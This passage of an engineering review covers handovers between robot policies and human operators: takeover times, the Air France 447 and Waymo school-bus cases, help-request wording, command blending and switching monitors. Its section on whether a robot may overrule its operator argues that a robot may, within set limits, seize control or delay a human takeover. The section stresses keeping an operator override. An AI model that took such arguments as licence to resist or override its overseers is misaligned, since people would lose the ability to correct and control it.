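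Practice also helps. Chiou, McCabe and colleagues (2021), in *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems*, had ten people use human-only switching and ten use the mixed-initiative system EMICS, for five simulated runs each. In the EMICS group, ratings of how well human and robot understood each other rose from 4.15 to 4.8 out of 5. Those who gave higher ratings started fewer switches and finished sooner. In the same experiment, *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems* (2023) found that the number of switches fell from run to run. Understanding also rose in the human-only group, from 4.25 to 4.7. That rise was not statistically significant, but it was so close to the EMICS group's that the study gives little reason to think mixed initiative builds understanding faster.

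### Whether a robot may overrule its operator

HierEMICS makes conflicts over control rarer, but it can still take control from an operator who wants to keep it. Researchers disagree about whether a robot should ever be able to do that, or to refuse a takeover.

The best reason for letting the robot start a handover is that the operator may be unable to act. The link may fail, or the operator may collapse or be busy talking to a rescue team. If only the human can switch control, the robot is then left without a driver. There is also evidence that people work well when the robot leads. In *I call shotgun!*, an early study with over 100 novices, the search went best when the robot drove and the human gave only occasional directions. Gombolay (2014) found that workers preferred to let a robot allocate the team's tasks when doing it themselves made the team less efficient. But the people in both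 studies were content to let the robot lead, so neither study shows what happens when a robot takes control from an operator who is in the middle of something.

A robot may also be justified in refusing a takeover. If it is halfway through setting down a heavy load, finishing the movement may be safer than handing control to an operator over a connection with a one-second delay. Tesla's cars already refuse in a limited way, since they check the connection and their own condition before accepting remote commands.

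The argument against letting the robot switch control is that its program may lack relevant information. Chiou and colleagues point out that a switch in the middle of a manoeuvre can cause a collision. False alarms also matter more once the robot can act on them. In the earlier example, more than five of every six alarms were false. A false alarm that only sends a request wastes some of the operator's time, but if every alarm disables the joystick, most will interrupt an operator who was doing nothing wrong. Letting the robot refuse to give up control is riskier still, because a robot with a faulty sensor may misjudge both its surroundings and whether a handover is safe. The operator's ability to take over is the main protection against that kind of fault.

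Much of the disagreement is about whether the robot or the operator has better information at the moment of the switch, which varies from case to case. One compromise is to let them negotiate. Chiou and colleagues suggest that an operator could decline to hand over control in mid-manoeuvre, while the program could insist in a critical situation. *A Negotiation-Theoretic Framework for Control Authority Transfer in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2022) takes up this idea. But negotiation needs a working link and a few seconds, so it cannot cover the emergencies in which the robot has the strongest case for acting alone.

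For those, the designer can set limits in advance. The valve robot's might be:

- The robot may stop a dangerous movement at any time, but it may not start a new one while the operator has control.
- If the link has been silent for a set time, the robot may take control, but only to reach its fallback state.
- The robot may delay a takeover only for a listed reason, such as a load in mid-air, and only for a set number of seconds.
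- A stop command from the operator takes effect at once, unless stopping would itself drop the load or hurt someone.

ArduPilot's lost-link procedure for drones already works much like the second limit.

The operator needs a way to override even the robot's power to stop itself. If the ceiling is coming down and the robot keeps stopping because dust in front of its laser looks like a wall, it will be trapped. The override should preferably be a button that the operator has to hold down, so that nobody can leave the protection switched off by mistake.

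## Getting the operator ready to take over and to answer correctly

A takeover, whether the human or the robot starts it, puts someone in charge who was not controlling the robot a moment earlier. The valve robot's operator looked at the scene for 25 seconds before taking over, but a real operator could look for that long and still miss an important detail. Studies of plant operators, pilots and drivers help explain why.

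### Why people take over badly

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, described how designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the rest to a person. That person has to watch a process that rarely goes wrong and take over when something happens that the designers did not foresee. Nobody can watch such a process attentively for much longer than half an hour. Skills also fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may be close to a beginner when taking over. Operators get less practice as automation becomes more reliable, and Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training.

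People also learn what a process is doing largely by controlling it. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A remote operator who opens a help request may have only seconds to understand what the robot is doing.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this effect in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The conditions ranged from no help, through advice and proposals that the participant could veto, to full automation. The expert system then failed, and participants had to decide alone. Those who had used full automation took longer to decide. They had noticed the displayed facts about as well as people who navigated by hand, but they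 understood less of what those facts meant for the journey. The harm was smaller when participants had stayed involved in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to passive watching. If they are right, leaving a robot's video open in the corner of a screen will not keep its operator ready to take over.

Even an attentive operator can misunderstand the automation. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline cockpits in the 1990s, wrote about automation surprise, which happens when an operator discovers that the automation is doing something they did not expect. A flight computer can change modes without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude. In an experiment they published in 1994, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated trip that tested their knowledge of the flight computer. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of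 the active mode or from gaps in their understanding of how the system worked, and these gaps mattered most in unusual situations when time was short. A learned policy has no list of modes for its operator to study, as a pilot can, so the operator has less information to help them understand a change in its behaviour.

The loss of Air France flight 447 shows how badly a sudden handover can go. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, and the autopilot disconnected. According to the French investigators' final report (2012), the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never recognised the stall. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. The stall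 warning probably added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speed became too low for the computer to accept as valid, and it came back when the pilot lowered the nose, which is the correct response to a stall.

### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from drivers sitting in the vehicle. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all in simulators. They measured the time from a request or a sudden event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average over 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but averages for single conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The slowest group had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry.

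Some of the studies compared two conditions directly:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long rather than short time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic present* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something else, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
| A request rather than none | −0.58 s |
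| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

\* Five or fewer studies.

The time budget is the time between the request and the point where the automation can no longer cope. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) emphasise in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* that an average is a poor basis for setting it because a few drivers take much longer than the rest. In one experiment they list, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times were log-normally distributed, as response times often are, one driver in twenty would need more than 7 seconds and one in a hundred more than 9.6.

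A quick takeover may also be a bad one. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues measured takeover time, not quality. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, links shorter takeovers with harsher braking and steering, more weaving and moderately more crashes. Part of the reason could be that emergencies cause both haste and crashes. But the two reviews disagree about urgency, which Zhang and colleagues link with faster takeovers and the 51-study review links with slower ones. They also disagree about traffic.

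Liang and colleagues conclude that results improve once the time budget exceeds the time the driver needs, but get worse again when it is far too long. One reason they cite is that a driver may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. The length of the budget matters more for a robot that keeps moving while it requests a takeover, because one that has already stopped can usually wait.

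### Why these times do not fit a remote operator

Takeover times in driving differ even between a simulator and a real car. Liang and colleagues analyzed records of 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' vehicles and calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. Those drivers were presumably test drivers already watching the road.

Remote operators differ from both groups in ways that are likely to slow them down. A driver in the car feels it brake, tilt or skid and can turn their head to look around. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), a paper on an interface for sending commands to automated cars, reports that remote operators find it very hard to judge speed, acceleration and the slope of the road, and cannot feel the pedals respond. Latency adds to these difficulties.

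The driver has also been in the vehicle all along, whereas a remote operator may never have watched the robot before, especially when looking after several. In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts specified the steps of remote driving and had the operator assess the situation after receiving the notification and before sending any commands. The driving studies measure the time to the driver's first action, which can come before the driver has understood the scene, and a remote operator could likewise grab the joystick in three seconds without understanding it.

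Comparable timings for remote operators are scarce. The 2025 work on remote-driving interfaces covers what operators need to see and do, and Waymo says only that its agents answer in "a matter of seconds". An older laboratory experiment is closer to a remote operator's situation, because its participants also watched a monitor and had no prior view of the traffic. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each scene, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and estimated their relative speeds. Their placement of the cars stopped improving at between 7 and 12 seconds, while their speed estimates were still improving at 20.

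Five seconds may therefore be enough for an operator to judge whether a taxi is clean, but is less likely to be enough to judge reliably whether a gap in traffic is safe. A collapsed building is much more complex than the three-lane road in the animated clips, so operators of disaster robots probably need longer.

### Attention in a nuclear exercise

Understanding the scene is difficult even for an operator who has controlled the robot from the beginning. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (Chiou, Epsimos and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-day exercise with KHG, which the German nuclear industry keeps on call for accidents. The researchers took part as trainee operators. KHG's robots had no autonomous functions, so the trainees controlled everything by hand from a truck.

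In the warm-up, operators drove a robot called Telemax out of a crowded warehouse and stacked small wooden blocks in a badly lit tent. The main mission was to enter a mock-up of a contaminated room and remove a radioactive object the size of an AA battery. The operator had to hook the door handle with a wire loop, then reverse the whole robot while controlling the arm to give the door room to open. The operator then had to drive over a steep ramp, search the floor through the robot's cameras, and handle a shielded container with a lid. As on every KHG mission, a second robot with its own operator followed Telemax and filmed it from outside.

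Three trainees carried out the mission, which took about 65 minutes on average. Two needed extra help. A team member acting as a safety spotter near the robot had to talk the operator through getting it out, but in a real accident there would be no spotter in the room.

Chiou and colleagues attribute poor performance mainly to the demands on the operator's attention. The operator had to work out the surroundings from narrow pictures of varying quality while controlling an arm with six joints, and each task made the other harder. Under stress, the trainees made many unnecessary movements, and they grew more tired as the mission went on.

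The evidence is informal, consisting of notes, photographs, videos and conversations, and the trainees were also the researchers, who favour giving robots more autonomy. The exercise also did not include a takeover from a policy. But these operators had warmed up and had driven the robot to the door themselves. Someone who takes over when the arm is already halfway into the container has done neither, and may not have a second robot's view.

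### Tesla's collisions under remote control

Response time matters less when the robot has stopped before the operator takes over. Motorhead found that in four of Tesla's five crashes under remote control, including one with a tree stump in Houston at 2 mph, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the operator took control. The report on the fifth crash does not explain why the car needed an operator.

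*Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces Tesla's descriptions of the crashes into a metal fence and a construction barricade. The operator who hit the fence had turned the car from the right-hand side of the street towards the opposite side. The operator who hit the barricade had driven straight ahead from a standstill. The safety monitors on board could see the street directly, but this did not prevent either crash.

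These descriptions and the one of the Houston crash don't include what the operators could see or how long they looked before moving. An incomplete view could explain all three crashes, but so could misjudging the car's speed and width.

The crash reports give no failure rate, and they are easy to miscount. According to Motorhead, two of the five reports do not record a remote operator in the driver-type field, and the operator appears only in the written description. The newsletter found no crashes under remote driving in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, but their staff do not normally drive the cars.

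### The wrong answer in Austin

An operator who only answers questions does not need to judge the car's width but still has to understand the scene. The school-bus case in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 is the clearest public example of a remote agent answering incorrectly. The most direct account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary statement that the agency may revise.

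At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a westbound school bus stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing, and its two stop arms extended from the driver's side towards the oncoming lanes. An oncoming Waymo with nobody on board was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car overtook the Waymo on its right and passed the bus. The remote agent then replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it.

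Several explanations are still possible, because the NTSB has established what happened but not why:

| | Established | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| The bus | It was loading children, with lights flashing and stop arms out | – |
| The car | It stopped, asked, and drove on after the answer | What its software had detected, and what made it ask |
| The agent | The agent was in Michigan and answered "No" | What the agent saw, how long they looked and why they gave that answer |
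| The cause | Nothing yet | The probable cause, and whether software, picture, question or agent contributed |

In *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, Shepardson (2026) fills one of these gaps prematurely, reporting for Reuters that the passing cars prompted the Waymo to ask the agent. The NTSB puts the events in that order but does not say that one caused the other. If Shepardson is right, the car treated other drivers' offences as a reason to doubt that the bus was loading. The agent may have seen the same cars go by and could have made the same inference.

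Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. The agency has added a 25 March incident to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026).

It is also unclear how many of the other cases involved a wrong answer. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Austin's school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars by January, some of them after the company's software update and recall. NHTSA's new investigation concerns a defect that could make cars stop or slow for a bus and then drive past it, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). A bystander could not distinguish this from a car that stops, asks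 a remote operator and gets the wrong answer. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026), but citations cover only the cases that the authorities pursue. To separate the two kinds of failure, a company has to log every question and answer together with what the vehicle did next.

Whatever the NTSB concludes, the question was badly worded. It combined a question about the type of vehicle with one about its signals, so "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or that the agent could not see any signals. The prompt as quoted also left out that the car would drive on if the answer was "No".

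### Writing the help request

The procedure below is for a robot that has already stopped or can otherwise wait safely. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of it than for others.

| Step | What the valve robot might do | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the operator | Play a sound and put a message on the screen | Driving experiments, though only a few |
| Show the situation | Send two live camera views, the last 20 seconds of video and the movement the policy had planned | Field practice, and experiments showing that passive supervisors understand less |
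| Ask about one fact | "Is the wheel cracked?" with the answers yes, no and cannot tell | No direct test; a response to the Austin case |
| Give its own evidence | Show the force readings at once, but its own conclusion only after the operator has answered | Indirect, from simulated flight tasks |
| Allow time to look | Allow about 10 seconds for a still scene, and 20 or more if things are moving | One laboratory experiment with traffic |
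| Check the answer | Compare it with the robot's own estimate, and ask a second person before an irreversible action | Probability theory, but experiments show that two people can share an error |

An audible alert saves little time compared with how long the operator spends looking at the scene. It mainly helps because an operator reading another robot's radiation figures might not notice a silent message for minutes.

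The display should show what the robot is doing, why it stopped and what it will do next, because operators ask these questions when automation surprises them. A short replay lets the operator see the slip that led to the request, which partly makes up for not having watched. Before the robot drives anywhere, the operator also needs to see the ground around its wheels or tracks, as the Houston stump shows. Extra pictures can overload the operator, and the trainees in the nuclear exercise already had more to attend to than they could manage. The view needed to answer the robot's question should be the largest, with the others one click away.

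For the school bus, the car could have asked "Is a stop arm out?" and "Are red lights flashing?" It would move only after a "No" to both, and would treat "cannot tell" as a "Yes". An agent who was distracted or had a poor picture could then answer truthfully, and the car would stay still. The car would also spend more time waiting behind buses that had already switched off their signals. Companies can test such wordings cheaply by showing agents recorded scenes with known answers and counting the wrong "Yes" and wrong "No" answers separately.

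It is harder to decide whether the robot should also suggest an answer. The operator may need the robot's evidence, but a suggestion can stop them looking for themselves. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which they knew to be fully reliable, contradicted it.

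A reasonable compromise is to separate evidence from conclusions. The valve robot should send its force readings with the request but withhold its conclusion about whether the wheel is cracked until the operator has looked at the picture and answered. The robot can then compare the operator's independent answer with its own conclusion and, if they differ, show both and ask again. If the robot is certain that something dangerous is happening, it should warn the operator at once, because a delay could do more harm than a biased answer.

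The viewing times in the table are starting points, and each site has to find its own figures through trials with its own operators and cameras. If the answer buttons were locked for ten seconds, the operator could still spend that time looking elsewhere. It is probably better to show no countdown and not to judge operators by their speed. For robots that keep moving while they ask, the time test must also include the time the operator needs.

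### When to check the answer

How far the robot should trust an answer depends on what it believed before it asked. Let q be its own estimate of the chance that the bus's signals are active, and h the chance that an agent answers wrongly. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

q × h / [q × h + (1 − q) × (1 − h)]

Suppose agents answer wrongly 2% of the time, whether or not the signals are on:

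| The car's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No"s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 90% | 16% | 0.4% |
| 99% | 67% | 4% |

A car that was 90% sure a bus was loading would face about a one-in-six chance of driving past a loading bus if it obeyed a single "No", so it should stay where it is and ask again. A designer can turn this into a rule by setting a maximum acceptable risk for each action and blocking the action whenever the calculated risk is higher. The calculation is only as good as the robot's estimate. When the robot is 90% sure, it has to be right about 90% of the time. If the car in Austin had failed to detect the stop arms, its estimate would have been too low to block anything.

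This check takes almost no time, so the robot can run it on every answer. The robot must also observe the scene again before moving.

A second person costs more and may not be independent of the first. In *Automation bias and errors: are crews better than individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events the computer had not flagged and to follow its wrong advice. Training people about this tendency reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but not how often they missed events. The second column of "No"s in the table would be far too optimistic if both agents saw the same poor picture or the same suggestion from the robot.

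The earlier cost figures show when a second operator is worthwhile. For the valve robot, the second operator's effort and a 20-second wait add 7 units of cost. If the first operator errs 1% of the time and the second catches 80% of those errors, the check is worthwhile only when a failure costs more than 7 / (0.01 × 0.8) = 875 units. A broken valve costs 500, so one operator is enough. If the second operator catches only 20% of the errors, the threshold rises to 3,500. Opening a sealed container of radioactive dust would probably cost more than either threshold. For such actions, the second operator should answer without seeing the first one's reply, preferably using a different camera.

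## Switching smoothly and deciding when to give control back

The valve robot's operator presses a button at 45 seconds and has control at 48. Suppose the operator wears a glove and the gripper copies the position of the glove's fingers. The gripper is closed around a spoke, but the operator's hand lies half open on the desk. If the program replaces the policy's commands with the operator's, the gripper opens at once, although the operator has not moved. Giving control back can cause a similar sudden movement, and someone or something also has to judge whether the policy can now handle the task.

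### Preventing the jump

One remedy is to keep the operator's controls matched to the robot's position. A leader arm is a small copy of the robot's arm that the operator moves by hand. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026), in *I3L*, fitted leader arms with motors that follow the policy's commands while the robot works alone. When the operator touches the grip, a sensor triggers the takeover, and the motors then mostly just support the leader arm's weight. The operator therefore starts from the position the policy had reached. The parts for one leader arm cost about $1,260.

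Motors on a leader arm cannot put an operator's fingers into position, so robots with human-like hands need another method. *Hand-in-the-Loop* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses relative commands. When the operator takes over, the program records the poses of the operator's hand and the robot's hand, and from then on it transfers only changes in the operator's hand pose to the robot. If the operator's fingertip moves towards the thumb, the robot's does too, and if the operator keeps still, the robot's hand stays still and keeps its grip.

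Two operators tested this on a two-armed robot. In the first test, they took over 30 times with each method while the robot held an electric drill, and 30 times while it held a bread clip. In the second, they already had control and had to pick up objects, so this test measures how well each method works after the switch.

| | Direct switching | Relative commands |
|---|---|---|
| Jump in the hand's joint commands, bread clip | 0.0438 | 0.000068 |
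| Jump in the hand's joint commands, drill | 0.0275 | 0.000265 |
| Moving small parts, mean time | 52.9 s | 42.8 s |
| Moving small parts, failed grasps in ten trials | 8 | 1 |
| Picking up the drill, mean time | 15.5 s | 14.4 s |
| Picking up the drill, trigger pressed | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Relative commands shrank the jump by 99.8% with the bread clip and 99% with the drill. Direct switching often made the robot drop the tool or let go of the drill's trigger, but with relative commands the robot kept its grip in nearly every takeover. The later gains are less certain, because the 19% saving in time came mostly from one operator, who went from 61.9 seconds to 45.6, while the other went from 43.9 to 40.0. Pressing the trigger was slightly harder with relative commands, because the robot's fingers no longer matched the operator's exactly and the operator could not feel the trigger.

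Li and colleagues also used their method to collect an hour of corrections for training. Across three long tasks, the resulting policies scored on average 19% higher than policies trained on an extra hour of ordinary teleoperation. The best results generally came from a copilot mode, in which the policy keeps control and the operator adds small corrections.

Old plans can disrupt a switch even when the hands match. A policy that plans 100 movements at a time and makes 30 a second queues up to 3.3 seconds of movement. If the queue isn't cleared at the takeover, the robot may later carry out movements planned for a scene that has since changed. In *HELP* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the program on the robot deletes the queue when the takeover signal arrives, then waits in standby until the operator's commands are coming through. On one of their robots, Ai and colleagues also delete pending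 plans when control returns to the policy, and the arm holds still until the policy has produced a new plan. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends timestamps, a way to cancel queued movements and a rule for handling expired ones, because plans from a distant computer can arrive late. The operator's commands need the same safeguards, since one sent just before the policy regains control may reach the robot just afterwards.

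### Blending two sets of commands

The program can also move gradually from the old command to the new one. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, do this over two seconds for a robot's hands:

command = (1 − α) × last command before the takeover + α × operator's live command

Here α is the number of seconds since the takeover divided by 2, up to a maximum of 1. If the valve robot's wrist is at 40 degrees and the operator's controller is at 70, the command is 47.5 degrees after half a second, 55 after one second and 70 after two. The wrist turns at 15 degrees a second. With a direct switch, the command would jump by 30 degrees in a single control step.

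For the first second, however, the old command counts for more than the operator's, so a stop command has to bypass the blend. Blending also doesn't correct a bad starting position. If the operator's hand is open, the gripper still lets go of the spoke, only more slowly. Zhu and colleagues reduce this risk by showing the operator's hand pose beside the robot's, so the operator can match them before taking over.

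Their operators can also send the robot back to any of its positions from the previous five seconds, before the mistake grew. This restores the robot's position but not the position of anything it has moved, so it would not help with a dropped jar. The researchers could not use takeovers for a task in which the robot turned a marker pen in its fingers, because rewinding the hand could not put the pen back in place.

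Some systems blend the two sets of commands for as long as the operator is giving input. The usual formula, which *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) states for wheeled robots, is

final command = α × human command + (1 − α) × robot command

The weight α can be constant, as in the equal blend included in *SAPS* (2026), or it can change over time. *BlenDAgger* (2026) gives the human more weight when the two commands differ, when the policy is in an unfamiliar situation, or when the human makes a large movement. It also smooths changes in the weight so that the operator can react to them.

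Blending two safe commands can produce an unsafe one. Suppose a robot is heading for a pillar, and the policy would pass 30 centimetres to the left of the pillar's centre while the operator would pass 30 centimetres to the right. An equal blend sends the robot into the pillar. With 80% of the weight on the operator, the robot passes 18 centimetres to the right of the centre, which is still a collision if it needs 25. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that in this kind of blending, the automation chooses its single best movement without considering the operator, and the program then averages that movement with the operator's input. More generally, *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) explains that the safe commands form a nonconvex set, meaning that a point between two safe commands may be unsafe.

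A takeover that blends over two seconds has the same weakness, because α passes through every value from 0 to 1. The simplest protection is to stop the robot before blending. If it has to keep moving, the program can check each blended command and block any that would cause a collision. In *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016), such a check keeps a car safe when a distracted driver suddenly looks up and jerks the wheel. But when the car has to merge into heavy traffic, the automation finds no route it rates as safe enough, so the check overrides the driver and leaves the car stuck.

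Another approach is to search for a safe movement instead of averaging two. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (Genua, Tabasso and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates from the operator's gaze and joystick input which object the operator wants. The more certain the estimate, the more the program steers towards that object, always keeping a minimum distance from obstacles. Twenty people took 4.4 seconds on average to pick up an item with this program, compared with 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two earlier methods of sharing control. However, the program started with a list of the six possible targets, which it would not have in a collapsed building, and the experiment did not compare it with unassisted teleoperation.

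### Why return is a separate decision

An operator takes over because something has gone wrong, but the policy is not necessarily ready to resume control when the alarm stops. The operator may have put the arm and the scene into a state that is new to the policy, and the original problem, such as steam over the wheel, may still be there.

Operators also misjudge when to give control back. *Res-HIL* (2026) has the operator release control once the robot is back in a "recoverable state". This is sensible, but the operator has to know what the policy can recover from. As Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *LazyDAgger*, the operator therefore has to guess how the robot will behave. An operator who gives control back too early may have to take over again, or may already be looking at another robot when the policy repeats its mistake. Waiting too long means doing work that the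 policy could have done.

Equipment faults can also give control back by accident. On the touch-sensitive grips that Ai and colleagues built, the signal must rise above 195 units to count as a touch and fall below 117 to count as a release. Either change must last for three consecutive readings, and the program then waits 0.3 to 0.5 seconds before it returns control, so a brief loss of contact has no effect. But if a sensor is disconnected or the touch data is more than half a second old, the program acts as if the operator had let go and passes control to the policy. In a laboratory, someone is close enough to intervene. A robot in a contaminated building should go to its fallback state instead, because losing the signal doesn't show that the operator has finished.

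### Keeping control from flipping back and forth

The two touch thresholds are an example of hysteresis, which means using one threshold to switch and a different one to switch back. The same idea works for a monitor's risk score. In the invented series below, a monitor scores the policy's proposed movement once a second. The policy keeps running in the background while the operator has control, and the monitor keeps scoring it. P means the policy has control, and H means the human does.

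| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk score | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| One threshold at 0.5 | P | H | P | H | H | P | H | P | P | P | P | P |
| The same, with a cooldown | P | H | H | H | H | P | P | P | P | P | P | P |
| Takeover above 0.5, return below 0.3 | P | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | P | P | P | P |
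| The same, with two checks in a row | P | P | P | P | H | H | H | H | H | H | H | P |

With one threshold, control changes six times in seven seconds. No operator could do anything useful in turns of one or two seconds.

A cooldown blocks any new switch for a set time, here the three checks after each change. It cuts the six switches to two, but the policy gets control back at check 6 with a score of 0.49, barely under the threshold. One second later the score is 0.52, and the cooldown keeps control from returning to the operator automatically. A cooldown should therefore never block a stop command or a takeover that the operator starts. A cooldown also cannot settle conflicts over control.

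Hysteresis makes the return better justified, because the score has to fall well below the level that caused the takeover. Requiring two checks in a row, known as a persistence count, also filters out the isolated low score at check 9. However, it delays the takeover from check 2 to check 5, so the robot should stop at the first high score and use the extra checks only to decide whether to call the operator. TEAR, the system for unreliable links, combines a second threshold with a short pause.

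LazyDAgger is an early use of hysteresis for learned robot policies. Its predecessor, SafeDAgger, predicts how far the robot's actions would differ from the human's and switches control in either direction when that prediction crosses a single threshold. The prediction can be wrong, and SafeDAgger often returned control to the robot too soon. LazyDAgger uses the prediction only to hand control to the human. It then compares the human's actual actions with those the policy proposes, and returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower threshold.

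Hoque and colleagues tested both methods on a real robot that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line it up and fold it. In ten trials each, the results were:

| | SafeDAgger | LazyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Successes | 2 | 8 |
| Switches of control, both directions | 53 | 21 |
| Actions by the human | 34 | 43 |

The human took slightly more actions with LazyDAgger than with SafeDAgger, but in fewer and longer turns. If each switch takes as long as five actions, the human spent the equivalent of 148 actions with LazyDAgger (5 × 21 switches + 43 actions) and 299 with SafeDAgger. Five of SafeDAgger's eight failures were trials that ran out of actions because the human's turns were too short to get the cloth past the difficult stage. Both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot did not ask for help when it should have, which a better rule for returning control cannot fix.

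LazyDAgger's test for returning control assumes that a policy that is ready to take over would do what the human is doing at that moment. If the human corrects the problem in a way the policy never learned, the difference between their actions stays large and the human keeps control indefinitely.

### AutoIntervene: checking the plan against past successes

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) avoids that assumption by comparing the policy's plan with recordings of successful work rather than with the operator's current movements. The system runs in five steps.

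1. It builds a memory from the recordings that trained the policy. Each entry pairs the camera images from one moment with the 40 movements that followed, which last a little over a second.
2. During a run, it takes the current images and the first 40 movements of the policy's plan, and finds up to 16 entries whose images look most similar. All three cameras have to match, because the worst match sets the score.
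3. Among those entries, it picks the three whose movements are closest to the plan, judging each arm separately and using the worse one. This gives two scores, one for how familiar the scene looks and one for how far the plan departs from what worked before.
4. It compares both scores with thresholds calculated from six successful demonstrations kept out of the training. While the policy has control, a score fails if it would rank among the worst 5% from those demonstrations. Before the policy can get control back, neither score may be among the worst 30%.
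5. It switches only after two consecutive decisions agree: two rejections pass control to the operator, and two acceptances return it.

The search in step 2 also depends on who has control. While the policy is working, the system searches only the current stage of the task and a little ahead, so that it doesn't match a similar-looking moment from another stage. While the operator is working, it searches the whole memory, because the operator may have finished several stages. The thresholds for handing control to the operator are set using the narrower search, and those for handing it back are set using the full search.

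Requiring two consecutive decisions is a weaker filter than it may seem, because the system checks 30 times a second under operator control, compared with five times a second under policy control. Two acceptances can therefore come a thirtieth of a second apart. For robots handling dangerous material, a designer would want the plan to look sound for longer before the operator gives control back.

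Tang and Zhi tested the switching on a robot opening the lid of a box. In ten runs they moved the box five centimetres so that the robot's grasp failed, and in ten others they left it alone. They compared AutoIntervene with LazyDAgger and with RND-DAgger, which measures how unfamiliar the robot's situation is and uses one threshold for switching in both directions. In the table, the number after RND-DAgger is its persistence setting for giving control back.

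| Monitor | Failures that led to a takeover | Takeovers that were valid | Due returns that happened | Returns that were valid | Normal runs interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 of 10 |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 0% | – | 8 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger, 5 | 80% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 9 of 10 |
| RND-DAgger, 30 | 80% | 16% | 75% | 12% | 9 of 10 |
| AutoIntervene without the scene score | 0% | – | – | – | 0 of 10 |
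| AutoIntervene without the plan score | 90% | 100% | 56% | 56% | 0 of 10 |

LazyDAgger never returned control, because the operator's recovery movements stayed too different from the policy's. With its longer persistence setting, RND-DAgger made more of the returns that were due, but most of its returns were still invalid. Soon after a return, its score could rise past the single threshold again and send control back to the operator. AutoIntervene needed both of its scores. Without the scene score, it missed every failure, because the policy kept proposing normal movements for a box that was no longer there. Without the plan score, it sometimes returned control when the scene looked right but the policy's next movements were still wrong.

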